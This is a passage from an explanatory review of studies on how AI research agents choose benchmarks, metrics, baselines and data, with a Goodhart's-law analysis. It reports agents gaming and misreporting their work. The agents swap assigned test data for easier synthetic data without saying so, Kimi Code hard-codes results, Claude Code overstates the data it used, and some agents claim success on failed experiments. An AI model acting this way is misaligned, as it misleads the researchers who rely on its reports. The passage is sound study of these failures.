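Agent Laboratory, by contrast, usually took the first four datasets on the list. With the scores shown, it chose at least one of the supplied datasets in 945 of its 1,000 runs, and it took the first four in 779 of those (82.4%). There are 4,845 ways to pick four datasets out of twenty, so an agent choosing four at random would be expected to pick the first four about 0.2 times in 945 runs.

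Hiding the scores made little difference. With the scores hidden, the system chose a dataset in 927 runs and took the first four in 738 of them (79.6%). The 2.8-point difference from the runs with visible scores is small enough to be due to chance.

Because the order changed every time, the first four benchmarks were a random mix of easy and hard ones, and Agent Laboratory showed no preference for either. This is a bad way to choose a benchmark, but it isn't benchmark chasing, since the prospect of a good result didn't influence the choice. Shuffling the list, or asking the agent to compare all the options before it picks, might fix a habit of taking whatever comes first, but it wouldn't stop an agent from favoring benchmarks that promise high scores.

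Outside an experiment, lists of datasets are rarely in random order. Dataset searches often return popular items first, and someone who writes example datasets into a prompt will probably start with the famous ones. An agent that picks the first four would then look like one that prefers popular benchmarks, and many such agents would choose the same few.

Accounts of the study sometimes fail to distinguish between the two systems. According to the published summary of a talk by Kasirzadeh (2025), *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, both systems cherry-picked easier benchmarks and peeked at test data during training. The paper she co-wrote found that only one preferred easy benchmarks and that neither peeked. Her co-author Nihar Shah's slides for a NeurIPS conference session, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), correctly attribute the preference for easy benchmarks to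 The AI Scientist-v2 alone.

Newer models may favour the top of a list less, although this depends on the model and the length of the list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions. The scores of the two largest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, changed much less than those of smaller models, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the bias in almost all models. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), language models picked from lists of five hotels. On average, they recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was listed fifth than when it was listed first. Most models were close to neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

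Position bias seems to increase with longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists that reached 160 candidates or more and found that they favoured answers near the front more as the list grew, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. The effect was strongest in smaller models. Yet in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which used a list of 48 titles, position bias was low for most models and higher for people. A current frontier model would probably spread its picks more widely over a list of twenty than Agent Laboratory did. But these studies tested choices of hotels and exam answers rather than benchmarks, and none tested a full research agent choosing its own data.

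### Choosing between two metrics

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems would pick whichever metric made their results look better. They offered two equally good measures of success: the shape-weighted accuracy described earlier and a colour-weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to strings with more distinct colours.

They then corrupted the test labels so that the two metrics would give different scores. In one version they mislabelled 30% of the strings that contain all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more. As a check, they ran a simple text classifier, which scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted metric and 71.5% on the colour-weighted one. In the other version they mislabelled 30% of the strings that contain all four colours, and the same classifier scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted metric and 61.6% on the colour-weighted one. An agent that picked metrics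 to get a higher score would report only the colour-weighted score in the first version and only the shape-weighted score in the second. They ran each system ten times for each combination of corrupted labels and metric order, for a total of forty runs per system.

The order of the metrics in the prompt strongly affected which ones Agent Laboratory used. When the shape-weighted metric came first, the system used it alone in all twenty runs, whether or not it gave the better score. When the colour-weighted metric came first, the system reported both in seventeen of twenty runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape-weighted score, which was the better of the two each time.

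The AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. In two more it reported only the shape-weighted score, both times in the version where that score looked worse. In the remaining 16 it replaced both with something else, such as the F1 score (a standard measure that combines false alarms and misses), the training loss or a metric of its own.

Agent Laboratory's three shape-weighted runs are weak evidence that it prefers metrics that make its results look better. Logs from the runs that listed the shape-weighted metric first show that the system chose its metric while planning, before it had any scores to compare. If it did the same in these three, it could hardly have known which metric would give the better result. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse by either system, though ten runs per combination are too few to detect a weak tendency. The sixteen substitutions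 are a bigger problem for readers of the papers, because a score on a home-made metric can't be compared with anyone else's.

### Datasets the agents made themselves

The study's most troubling result on data came from a test for leakage, meaning that a program learns from test data it should not have access to. Luo and colleagues gave the systems no choice of benchmark in this test. They assigned a single dataset of symbol strings, with 10,000 in its test set, and flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random without telling the systems. A program that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70%. A score well above that limit would suggest that the program had access to the test labels.

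Each system did twenty runs. The AI Scientist-v2 went over the limit in five of them, scoring 80.3% once, 97.5% once and 100% three times. The code showed no leakage. In those five runs, the system either used a small part of the assigned data or generated its own strings, without the flipped labels that made a perfect score impossible. Agent Laboratory went slightly over the limit once, scoring 71% against a limit of 70% after testing on a subset. In another run, it made up a dataset and scored 66%, which would have raised no suspicion.

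Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers mentioned the change, and some of The AI Scientist-v2 papers didn't either. A reader would have assumed 100% was the accuracy on the assigned benchmark. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) brought these impossible scores to a wider audience.

These swaps aren't benchmark chasing, because people had assigned the benchmark. They may be worse, since the published claim is false, but the cause could be much the same. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs is speed, since training and prototyping are faster on a small or synthetic dataset. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback rewards quick routes to a high score. In a separate test of that feedback, they examined which finished experiment a system prefers, but they didn't test whether the feedback caused the swaps. The swaps do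 show that assigning a benchmark isn't enough to make an agent use it.

### Newer agents

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the benchmark-selection experiment on 2026 agents, though several studies from this year come close.

*EvalResearchBench* (2026) evaluates whether agents can design a cheap test that predicts how models will do on 14 expensive benchmarks. The agents have freedom over what to measure, but people chose the 14 benchmarks, and an agent does well only if its test predicts results on them. The study therefore doesn't show what agents would choose if an easy evaluation served them better.

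Two other papers test research integrity more broadly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 33 dilemmas in which finishing the task conflicts with honest practice, and found problems in 34.2% of 231 runs. Every model failed at least once. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 model variants multiple-choice questions about requests from colleagues, some improper and some legitimate. The average score was 68.7 out of 100. Step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference in seven of the nine models tested with and without it. These results make it unsafe to assume that newer models no longer have the problem, although answering questions about misconduct is very different from choosing a dataset.

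The closest evidence on current models comes from statistics. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would yield a statistically significant result by chance in about 5% of such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four was 98%.

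They also measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on whether the result looks good. After the agent finishes, they rerun it many times on random parts of the data and compare how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable with how often it picks it overall. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 stuck to the same analysis throughout. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

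As in the experiment with the SOTA scores, the experimenters kept the agent fixed and varied how favourable an option looked. But these agents could see their results before choosing, and they were choosing among analyses of one dataset. A bias of this kind makes it more plausible that current agents would also favour benchmarks that make their results look good. We can't infer from it how strongly they would favour them, or whether they would do so before seeing any results.

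The wording of the request probably matters a great deal. The word "compelling" encourages agents to look for something significant, much as "your algorithm's strengths" encourages them to look for a suitable benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents research questions to answer and were surprised to see the opposite tendency. The agents began with more marketable claims, then dropped them in favour of negative results.

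## What agents choose when the research question is open

Luo and colleagues gave each agent a list of twenty datasets. On an ordinary project, an agent has only a topic or a question and must find or create its own data. Several 2026 studies recorded what agents chose in that situation. None varied how easy a dataset looked while keeping everything else the same, so they are better evidence of what agents choose than of why they choose it.

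The largest of these studies is ResearchArena. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 computer science topics, such as computer vision and compiler optimisation, to three coding agents: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent worked on each topic three times, producing 117 papers in total. Each time, the agent had only short guidelines and came up with the idea, ran the experiments on a single machine and wrote the paper. Two of the researchers then checked each paper against its code and logs.

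Kirgis and colleagues ran two "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. One question was whether adjusting a language model's weights can control separate traits of its "persona". The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

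*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to get from a research idea to a finished paper with little human help. People chose which ideas to pursue, but the agents planned the datasets, baselines and metrics. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

### Small and synthetic data

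Zhang and colleagues called a paper underpowered if its experiments were too limited, for example if they used one small dataset or one model size where several would be normal, or one random seed for a comparison that depends on chance. A paper also counted if it presented itself as a pilot or feasibility study with limited evidence. About half of the 117 papers met this definition.

| Agent | Underpowered | Experiments planned per run | Method papers | Empirical studies | Benchmark papers |
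|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25.6% | 10.6 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Codex | 41.0% | 5.7 | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Kimi Code | 82.1% | 13.2 | 79% | 10% | 10% |

These rates don't measure how often the agents chose easy benchmarks. A paper that used one seed on a very hard dataset could count as underpowered, while one that used five saturated datasets might not.

The guidelines may also have raised the rates. They told the agents to fix a random seed, and to cut seeds, model sizes or datasets if the plan didn't fit the time available. But they also told the agents to use several datasets when claiming that a result generalises, so a broad claim based on one dataset violated the guidelines.

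Codex tended to plan small studies. One of its papers tested whether extra text descriptions help CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise corrupted pictures, using a single version of CLIP on CIFAR-10. Another paper, described in its title as a "12-item" pilot, checked whether accepted answers on the programming site Stack Overflow still work after software libraries change. With 12 items, each answer changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

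Kimi Code planned more experiments than the other agents but spent the least time on its projects, about four hours each compared with 13 for Claude Code. In 77% of its papers, the reported results or settings didn't match the code and output. In one, it hard-coded the benchmark results and added random variation to them. The choice of dataset hardly matters if the agent never ran the test, so Kimi Code's papers are weak evidence about benchmark choice.

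Claude Code had the lowest underpowered rate, but it sometimes exaggerated how much data it had used. A paper on compilers reported results on 87 test programs, but the files supported only 20. The paper also relied heavily on synthetic programs.

The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or roughly $9 each. To test whether limited resources explained the small experiments, Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on the eight topics that need a graphics card, using faster H100 cards with 80 GB of memory instead of 48. The papers got no better on average, and AI reviewers that could see the code scored them slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute isn't the bottleneck. This is reasonable for Codex, but they didn't rerun Kimi Code, which had by far the highest underpowered rate. They also reported review scores for the new papers but not an underpowered rate, so it's unclear whether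 Codex used the extra compute to test on more data.

The shadow evaluations are stronger evidence that money isn't the main constraint. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 in model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had instructions to use what was left. They still relied on small, hand-made or synthetic data.

In the persona project, the agent picked five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It wrote small sets of training examples itself or generated them with a model. Its main measure of a trait was the share of words in the model's output that appeared on a list for that trait. David Africa, one of the authors who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this could be circular, because training a model on cheerful text will probably make it use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper has changed. Africa also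 noted that the results didn't hold up when the agent expanded to ten traits, and suggested starting from an established list such as the "big five" personality traits.

This word count is the closest thing to benchmark chasing in either shadow evaluation, because the agent chose a measure on which success was easy to show. It is unclear from the logs whether the agent chose it for that reason. It may have chosen it because counting words takes less work than almost any other way to measure style.

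The tabular project needed data that change between training and use. The agent took real tables from OpenML, a public repository, and created most of the changes artificially. For example, it moved every label to the next class, which changed the correct answers but not the inputs. It used data with natural changes only in a final set of experiments.

According to a review by Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, the agent's detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on synthetic changes and 0.60 on real ones. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a harmful change a higher alarm score than a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector's advantage over guessing was therefore less than half as large on real changes. The synthetic data made the method look better than it was, although the agent also reported the weaker result.

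When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent did find and use a dataset with a real-world shift. Its experiments were still underpowered. It spent most of its time trying out hypotheses and had used most of its credits by the time it began to test one at scale.

### Older and weaker baselines

All three agents in ResearchArena tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their related-work sections covered newer ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The guidelines can't explain the tendency, because they called for at least two baselines, one of them strong or recent.

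Comparing a new method with an outdated baseline can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose an older method scores 80%, a newer one 88% and the agent's method 85%. The agent's method beats the older one by five points but trails the newer one by three. Reporting only the comparison with the older method would be misleading even if the benchmark were hard, fresh and well designed.

An agent might therefore choose old baselines to show a visible improvement, but it might also choose them to save effort. Older methods are more likely to have well-tested code, and they appear more often in a model's training data. An experimenter could separate these explanations by supplying working code for both the old and new baselines and checking whether the agent still leaves out the new ones.

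Sometimes the agent seems to have missed the most relevant earlier work. Claude Code wrote a paper on how the steps of a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another. The paper closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but did not cite it or compare results with it.

A baseline can also be weak because the agent built it badly. One of the four projects Trehan and Chopra followed aimed to improve Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan actions. The agent rewrote Dreamer in a different software framework and accidentally gave it rewards of zero throughout training. The rebuilt baseline performed 95% below published results. Almost any method would look good next to it, but the automated evaluation detected the problem and marked the comparison invalid.

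In the tabular shadow evaluation, the agent's detector beat two published ones, D3M and Detectron, on synthetic data. Nguyen asked why the agent had written its own version of D3M when the original code was public. The agent also never compared its detector with the other two on real shifts. It's therefore hard to know how much of the lead came from a better method.

### Familiar defaults

Agents often default to whatever was common in their training data. In one of the four attempts, the agent had to get artificial players to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It kept installing DeepMind's original Hanabi software, which is no longer maintained. Trehan and Chopra told it to use an alternative, but whenever an unrelated error occurred, it attributed the error to the new software and switched back.

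Familiarity is the only one of the three explanations that fits the agent's choice of the old software, which kept failing and so was neither easy to use nor likely to produce a good result. Something similar happened with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing safety measures. Some of the requests have a separate context field, which the agent at first ignored because it assumed a standard layout of prompts and responses.

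It's harder to tell whether agents also default to familiar benchmarks. The guidelines in ResearchArena called for standard benchmarks "when possible", so a famous dataset in one of those papers may only mean that the agent followed instructions. The titles don't help either, since hardly any of the 117 name a standard dataset.

The 166 papers from FARS would be a better source, because that system chose its own benchmarks. No one appears to have published a count of the datasets and models those papers used. Zhang and colleagues scored 102 of them with an AI reviewer, but the scores don't show which data the papers used. A useful count would also record which datasets were already on the system's shared storage, because otherwise a preference for famous datasets would be hard to distinguish from a preference for data already stored there.

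There is some evidence that agents concentrate on the same topics. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature published through 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research.

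The 1,136 human papers on automated research covered 200 different tasks. The same number of proposals from agents using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covered only 36 when the agents had just the definition of the area and what they could find in the literature. Giving the agents a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, with the share of papers on each, raised the number only to 39. Assigning each agent a topic raised it to 125, and also letting the agents see one another's earlier proposals raised it to 192.

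This count covers tasks rather than datasets, for one model in one area. Still, agents that keep returning to the same few tasks will probably reuse the same few benchmarks, which would add to the overuse of public test sets. Assigning topics may be a fairly easy remedy, since it more than tripled the number of tasks.

### Tests with no room to improve

There is less evidence of agents choosing saturated benchmarks than of their other kinds of poor choice. None of these studies counted how many of the agents' papers relied on one. The best example comes from another of Trehan and Chopra's four attempts, and it looks more like a mistake than a way to get an impressive score.

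The agent tested a method for improving planning in environments where the same action can have different results. It used FrozenLake, a toy game in which a player crosses a small grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. The baseline's rate of catastrophic failures was already close to zero, as was the new method's, so the experiment couldn't show whether the new method was better. The agent also used only one random seed.

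FrozenLake is easy enough that an agent aiming for a high score might have chosen it, but this also makes it a poor choice for showing an improvement. The automated evaluation flagged this problem and recommended a harder environment.

The agent had also simplified the method, which was supposed to combine a learned model of the environment with a tree search that looks ahead through possible sequences of actions. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps. The agent dropped the tree search and switched to actor-critic, a simpler standard method. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and they saw it in three of the four attempts. Such drift can make a result less informative even if the benchmark stays the same, because the experiment no longer tests the original idea.

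### Negative results

If agents mainly chased good scores, their papers should mostly report that a new method beats an old one. Kimi Code's papers come closest to this pattern, with 79% proposing a method. By contrast, 87% of Codex's papers are empirical studies, which often test whether something works at all. These categories are rough, since Zhang and colleagues classed none of Codex's papers as benchmark papers even though several have titles that describe the work as a benchmark.

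Nine of the 117 paper titles in ResearchArena state a negative result, five of them by Codex. Seven of Codex's 39 titles contain the word "pilot" or "feasibility". An agent that aimed only to impress readers would be unlikely to choose such titles.

The shadow evaluations are even harder to reconcile with score chasing. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents then dropped those hypotheses after quick tests on limited data.

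The persona agent had planned to compare three methods and spend about 42 hours exploring, but it settled on one method after five hours. It had aimed to show that the traits would carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but an early test found no effect, so it dropped that claim. Later it compared its approach with a rival method on an equal training budget. The comparison overturned its main finding, and it reported that too.

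The tabular agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that a detector based on the model's internal workings couldn't beat one that ignores them. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Small experiments make this kind of mistake likely. Suppose a new method beats the old one on 65% of all datasets. In an experiment on twenty datasets, it needs at least fifteen wins to pass the usual significance test, and it will get them only about a quarter of the time. An agent that abandons an idea after it fails one such experiment will discard most ideas this good.

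Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented data to support a stronger conclusion. Before the experiments, seven of eleven collaborators had predicted they would find selective reporting in at least one project.

A less flattering explanation for the negative results is that the agents had to hand in a paper, and a negative result is nearly always available. Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators thought that settling on one so early was similar to reward hacking, in which an AI system meets the literal terms of its goal without doing what people wanted. AI reviewers in ResearchArena also gave credit for honesty about negative results. An agent could therefore choose a weak test because it could write up any outcome, even though the resulting scores looked bad.

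The main finding of Trehan and Chopra's one successful project also came from a failure. The agent tried to detect attempts to bypass a language model's safety training by checking whether the model's answers to the same prompt were inconsistent. It tested the idea on two established benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The detector missed between 85% and 98% of the attacks, and simpler methods did better. The agent then changed the project's aim to explaining why the detector failed. It found that well-trained models tend to refuse in the same words every time, which was useful to learn despite the detector's poor scores.

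The four attempts don't show that agents generally prefer modesty, though. Trehan and Chopra also saw agents declare success when an experiment had clearly failed, and describe ordinary work as the first of its kind. In the successful project, people had to point out faulty output and statistical problems before the paper reported them properly.

### Where agents and human researchers part ways

In the shadow evaluations, the agents started with good hypotheses but ran into trouble when they had to test them. *IdeaTaste* found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Zhong and colleagues broke each proposal and each human paper into parts, including the problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model then judged whether a proposal matched a human paper on each part.

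In machine learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with assigned topics matched 1.8% of the human papers on the problem but only 0.04% on the research plan, or about two papers out of 5,188. Human papers also matched one another less often on plans (7.2%) than on problems (28.3%), because plans are more specific, but the model was proportionally much further behind them on plans. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, reached roughly a third of the human level on every part, so not all models are especially weak at planning.

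To check whether proposals that differ from published work might still be good, eleven reviewers read 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, the proposals averaged 50 and the human papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47. Proposals and human papers differed by only about four points in presentation.

Zhong and colleagues ran no experiments, and a research plan includes much more than its datasets, so these results can't show whether the agents chose easier benchmarks. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive. The human papers are an imperfect standard too, because researchers also tend to rely on a few well-known datasets.

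A smaller study looked at which direction models choose for a project already under way. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps. One step in each pair came from a recent paper's authors and the other from a similar paper. Models saw each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't count as a preference. The models chose the authors' suggestion both times in 45% to 67.5% of the pairs, and the alternative both times in 15% to 36%.

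The study doesn't establish that models favour new methods over building better datasets, as they might if they preferred work with a quick measurable gain. Of the 169 cases in which a model consistently chose the alternative, 55 swapped method work for work on data or infrastructure, or the reverse. Another 35 moved from work on methods or applications towards scaling a result up or extending it to new settings. Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust these counts for how often each kind of choice was offered.

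Models can also be poor at learning from earlier attempts. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI, a research group, in which frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 played a complex board game and could keep notes on what they learned. The models did not improve, even after 30 trials. A board game is very different from research, but an agent that learns little from its failures is less likely to replace a poor test with a better one.

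### How much of this is benchmark chasing

These studies provide evidence for two of the three conditions for benchmark chasing. The agents usually had a lot of freedom to choose, and both shadow evaluations and about half of the ResearchArena papers relied on experiments too limited to support much of a conclusion.

Only weak evidence supports the remaining condition, that the agents chose tests because a good result would be easy to show. Old baselines and the circular word count would both help an agent show a good result, but they also save work. A preference for quick, familiar tests would explain those choices, and also the small datasets, the unspent credits and the early negative results. A preference for good scores does not easily explain why the agents so readily reported that their own methods had failed.

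Luo and colleagues found that The AI Scientist-v2 had a preference for high reported scores, which may still influence these choices when an agent can see such scores. In open projects, however, the evidence better supports the worry that agents settle for tests that are easy to run. Hiding SOTA scores would do little about that. It would probably help more to require an agent to show, before it starts, that its test could detect the effect it is looking for.

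## Whether measured improvement replaces scientific significance

Luo and colleagues found a preference for easy datasets in one agent, with one prompt and a list of code names. A more general argument predicts that research agents will drift towards easy benchmarks whichever model they run on, because a program can measure an improvement but can't measure importance. It goes like this:

1. Agents keep the ideas and experiments that score well.
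2. The score they can compute is a measured gain, such as extra points over a baseline.
3. The ease of showing a gain is a poor guide to how much the result matters.
4. No later step corrects the choice.
5. Their targets therefore drift towards easy benchmarks that teach little.

The argument does not assume that the agent wants to look good. Each of its premises is true of some systems, but the premises are not always all true of the same system.

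A hypothetical example shows how much the ranking method could matter. Suppose an agent can run only one of two projects. Project A tunes a known method on a familiar dataset and has a 60% chance of a visible gain worth 1 unit to the field. Project B tries a new idea on a hard problem and has a 10% chance of a gain worth 20 units. The agent will pick A if it ranks projects by their chance of a gain, but B if it ranks them by expected value (the chance multiplied by the worth), which is 0.6 units for A and 2.0 for B.

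A hundred A projects would produce about 60 improvements worth 60 units in total, while a hundred B projects would produce about ten, worth 200 units in total. Anyone who only counted the improvements would think the agent doing A projects was far more productive.

However, B has the higher expected value only if a success is worth more than 6 units. An agent that doubted its estimate of 20 and thought 5 more realistic would pick A even if it were maximizing expected value. The example also treats failures as worthless, although a careful negative result on a hard problem can be more informative than a gain on an easy one. So the harm depends on whether agents ignore the worth of a result or can't estimate it well enough to act on it.

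### What agents keep

Some agents select changes by score alone. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks in *FML-bench*. They describe Autoresearch, the simplest of the six, as a greedy hill-climber because it keeps a code change only if the validation score strictly improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a paper on robot navigation, starts from the criticism that such loops end up just raising the score on whatever metric they optimise and stop testing the hypotheses behind the experiments.

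But this selection happens within a project, after people have chosen its target. For targets to drift, something has to select between projects. For example, an agent could remember which of its past benchmarks produced gains, or a developer could keep the version of the agent that reports the most improvements. The first AI Scientist could in principle use review scores to generate its next round of ideas, but its published runs didn't do so. In the open-ended studies of 2026, agents often dropped a promising claim and reported a negative result instead. Drift from project to project is therefore still a prediction. Even without it, an agent could make a single bad choice of target by guessing in advance where a gain will come easily.

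### Choosing experiments and choosing targets

Agents have become very good at picking experiments once someone else has picked the target. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only design and interpretation. It has eight new tasks, such as curating training data or modelling human preferences, each with a fixed score. The model under test proposes experiments and reads the reports, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

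They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

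Jaffe and Sherburn say they don't measure "picking problems worth solving". An agent could be excellent at carrying out two kinds of project and still always choose the same kind.

One of their side experiments comes closer to testing how models choose a target. In four of the tasks, they withheld the metric and the validation data and told the models only that the result would be judged by a hidden score. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts had been able to see the metric.

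Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on those sets often predicted the hidden score badly. An easy test would not have helped either model, because only the hidden score counted. So at least one fairly recent model tries to choose a relevant measure when it has a reason to.

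Contrary to the second premise, agents can also estimate things other than measured gain, though less well. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in its run. The models' accuracy is already halfway between that of simply guessing the previous score and the best that random variation allows.

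Judging the worth of research seems harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance.

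In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models propose small experiments based on recent papers on language processing, forecast the results and rank the proposals. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the outcomes, rating 194 as sound, valuable and new. The proposing models' first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than random picks would, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than taking the first experiment each model proposed.

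These studies use different tasks, so their numbers aren't comparable. Still, an agent that predicts scores fairly well but judges scientific worth only slightly better than chance has a good reason to rely on the scores. It would favor A even if it had no preference for easy wins.

### Goodhart's law and the choice of a target

People often sum up this worry as Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark was narrower, about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the real goal, can break its connection with that goal.

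In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the option with the highest proxy value selects partly for error. An agent that estimates the promise of thirty projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually have overestimated it, but it will still do better on average than if it had chosen at random. Random error alone therefore can't explain a drift towards worse targets.

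The extremal form of Goodhart's law arises when a relationship holds over the usual range but breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Among ordinary research projects, those where a gain is easier to achieve may well be more important too, because a good method tends to help on many datasets. But projects where a gain is nearly certain probably use toy data or a weak baseline, or address a problem that someone has already solved. No one seems to have measured this for research agents.

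In the causal form, someone changes the proxy directly without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises students' marks without teaching them anything. An agent does much the same when it replaces a strong baseline with a weak one, because its measured gain increases but its method doesn't improve.

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law involves a second party with its own aims. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this "cobra effect", the second party finds a factor that was constant or unobserved when the officials set the reward, and changes it to collect more. The choice of benchmark is such a factor. When people assigned the benchmark, a larger gain usually meant a better method, but an agent that chooses its own benchmark can get a larger gain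 by switching to a different one.

The causal and adversarial forms therefore fit the choice of target best, and the regressional form fits the later stage, when an agent tries many variants and keeps the winner. These problems need different remedies because more repeated runs will reduce random error but will only make a gain over a weak baseline look more certain.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that "regressional" stretches the law well beyond its original meaning. The second objection is fair here. If every choice of the best-looking option counts as Goodhart's law, then the law applies trivially to research agents, as it does to everyone.

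When an agent uses measured improvement as a proxy for scientific significance, the damage depends on how far the two can diverge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that a long tail makes harm more likely. An agent that selects hard for gains will end up on the few benchmarks where gains are enormously easier to show than their worth justifies, if such benchmarks exist. If every benchmark is off by only a modest amount, selecting harder merely stops helping.

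### The best of twenty equal variants

A measured gain may be only noise. Suppose an agent writes twenty variants of a method, all exactly as good as the baseline, and each variant's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the agent runs each variant once and keeps the highest score, the winner will appear about 0.9 points better than the baseline on average, because the highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

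If the variants really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner will appear to lead the average variant by about 1.3 points, and half of that lead will disappear when the agent reruns the winner.

Running every variant eight times would cut the false lead from 0.93 to about 0.33 points. Rerunning only the winner on fresh random seeds, and reporting only the new scores, takes less compute. The new scores aren't inflated, because the agent didn't use them to choose the winner.

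Jaffe and Sherburn found that people were better than models at telling real improvements from random variation. In the strongest human runs, people measured the random spread in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

On a benchmark with two points of headroom, a false lead of 0.9 points could be the whole result.

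### The headroom objection

The argument seems wrong about which benchmarks agents would choose. A saturated test leaves hardly any room for improvement, so agents that seek only measured gains should prefer hard, unsaturated tests, the kind most critics want them to use.

This objection defeats the simplest version of the argument, but an agent can regain room to show improvement in several ways. It can compare its method with an older baseline, as the agents in ResearchArena tended to do, whatever their reasons. It can also use a smaller model, for which the benchmark isn't saturated. Using a smaller model is misleading only if the paper then claims general progress.

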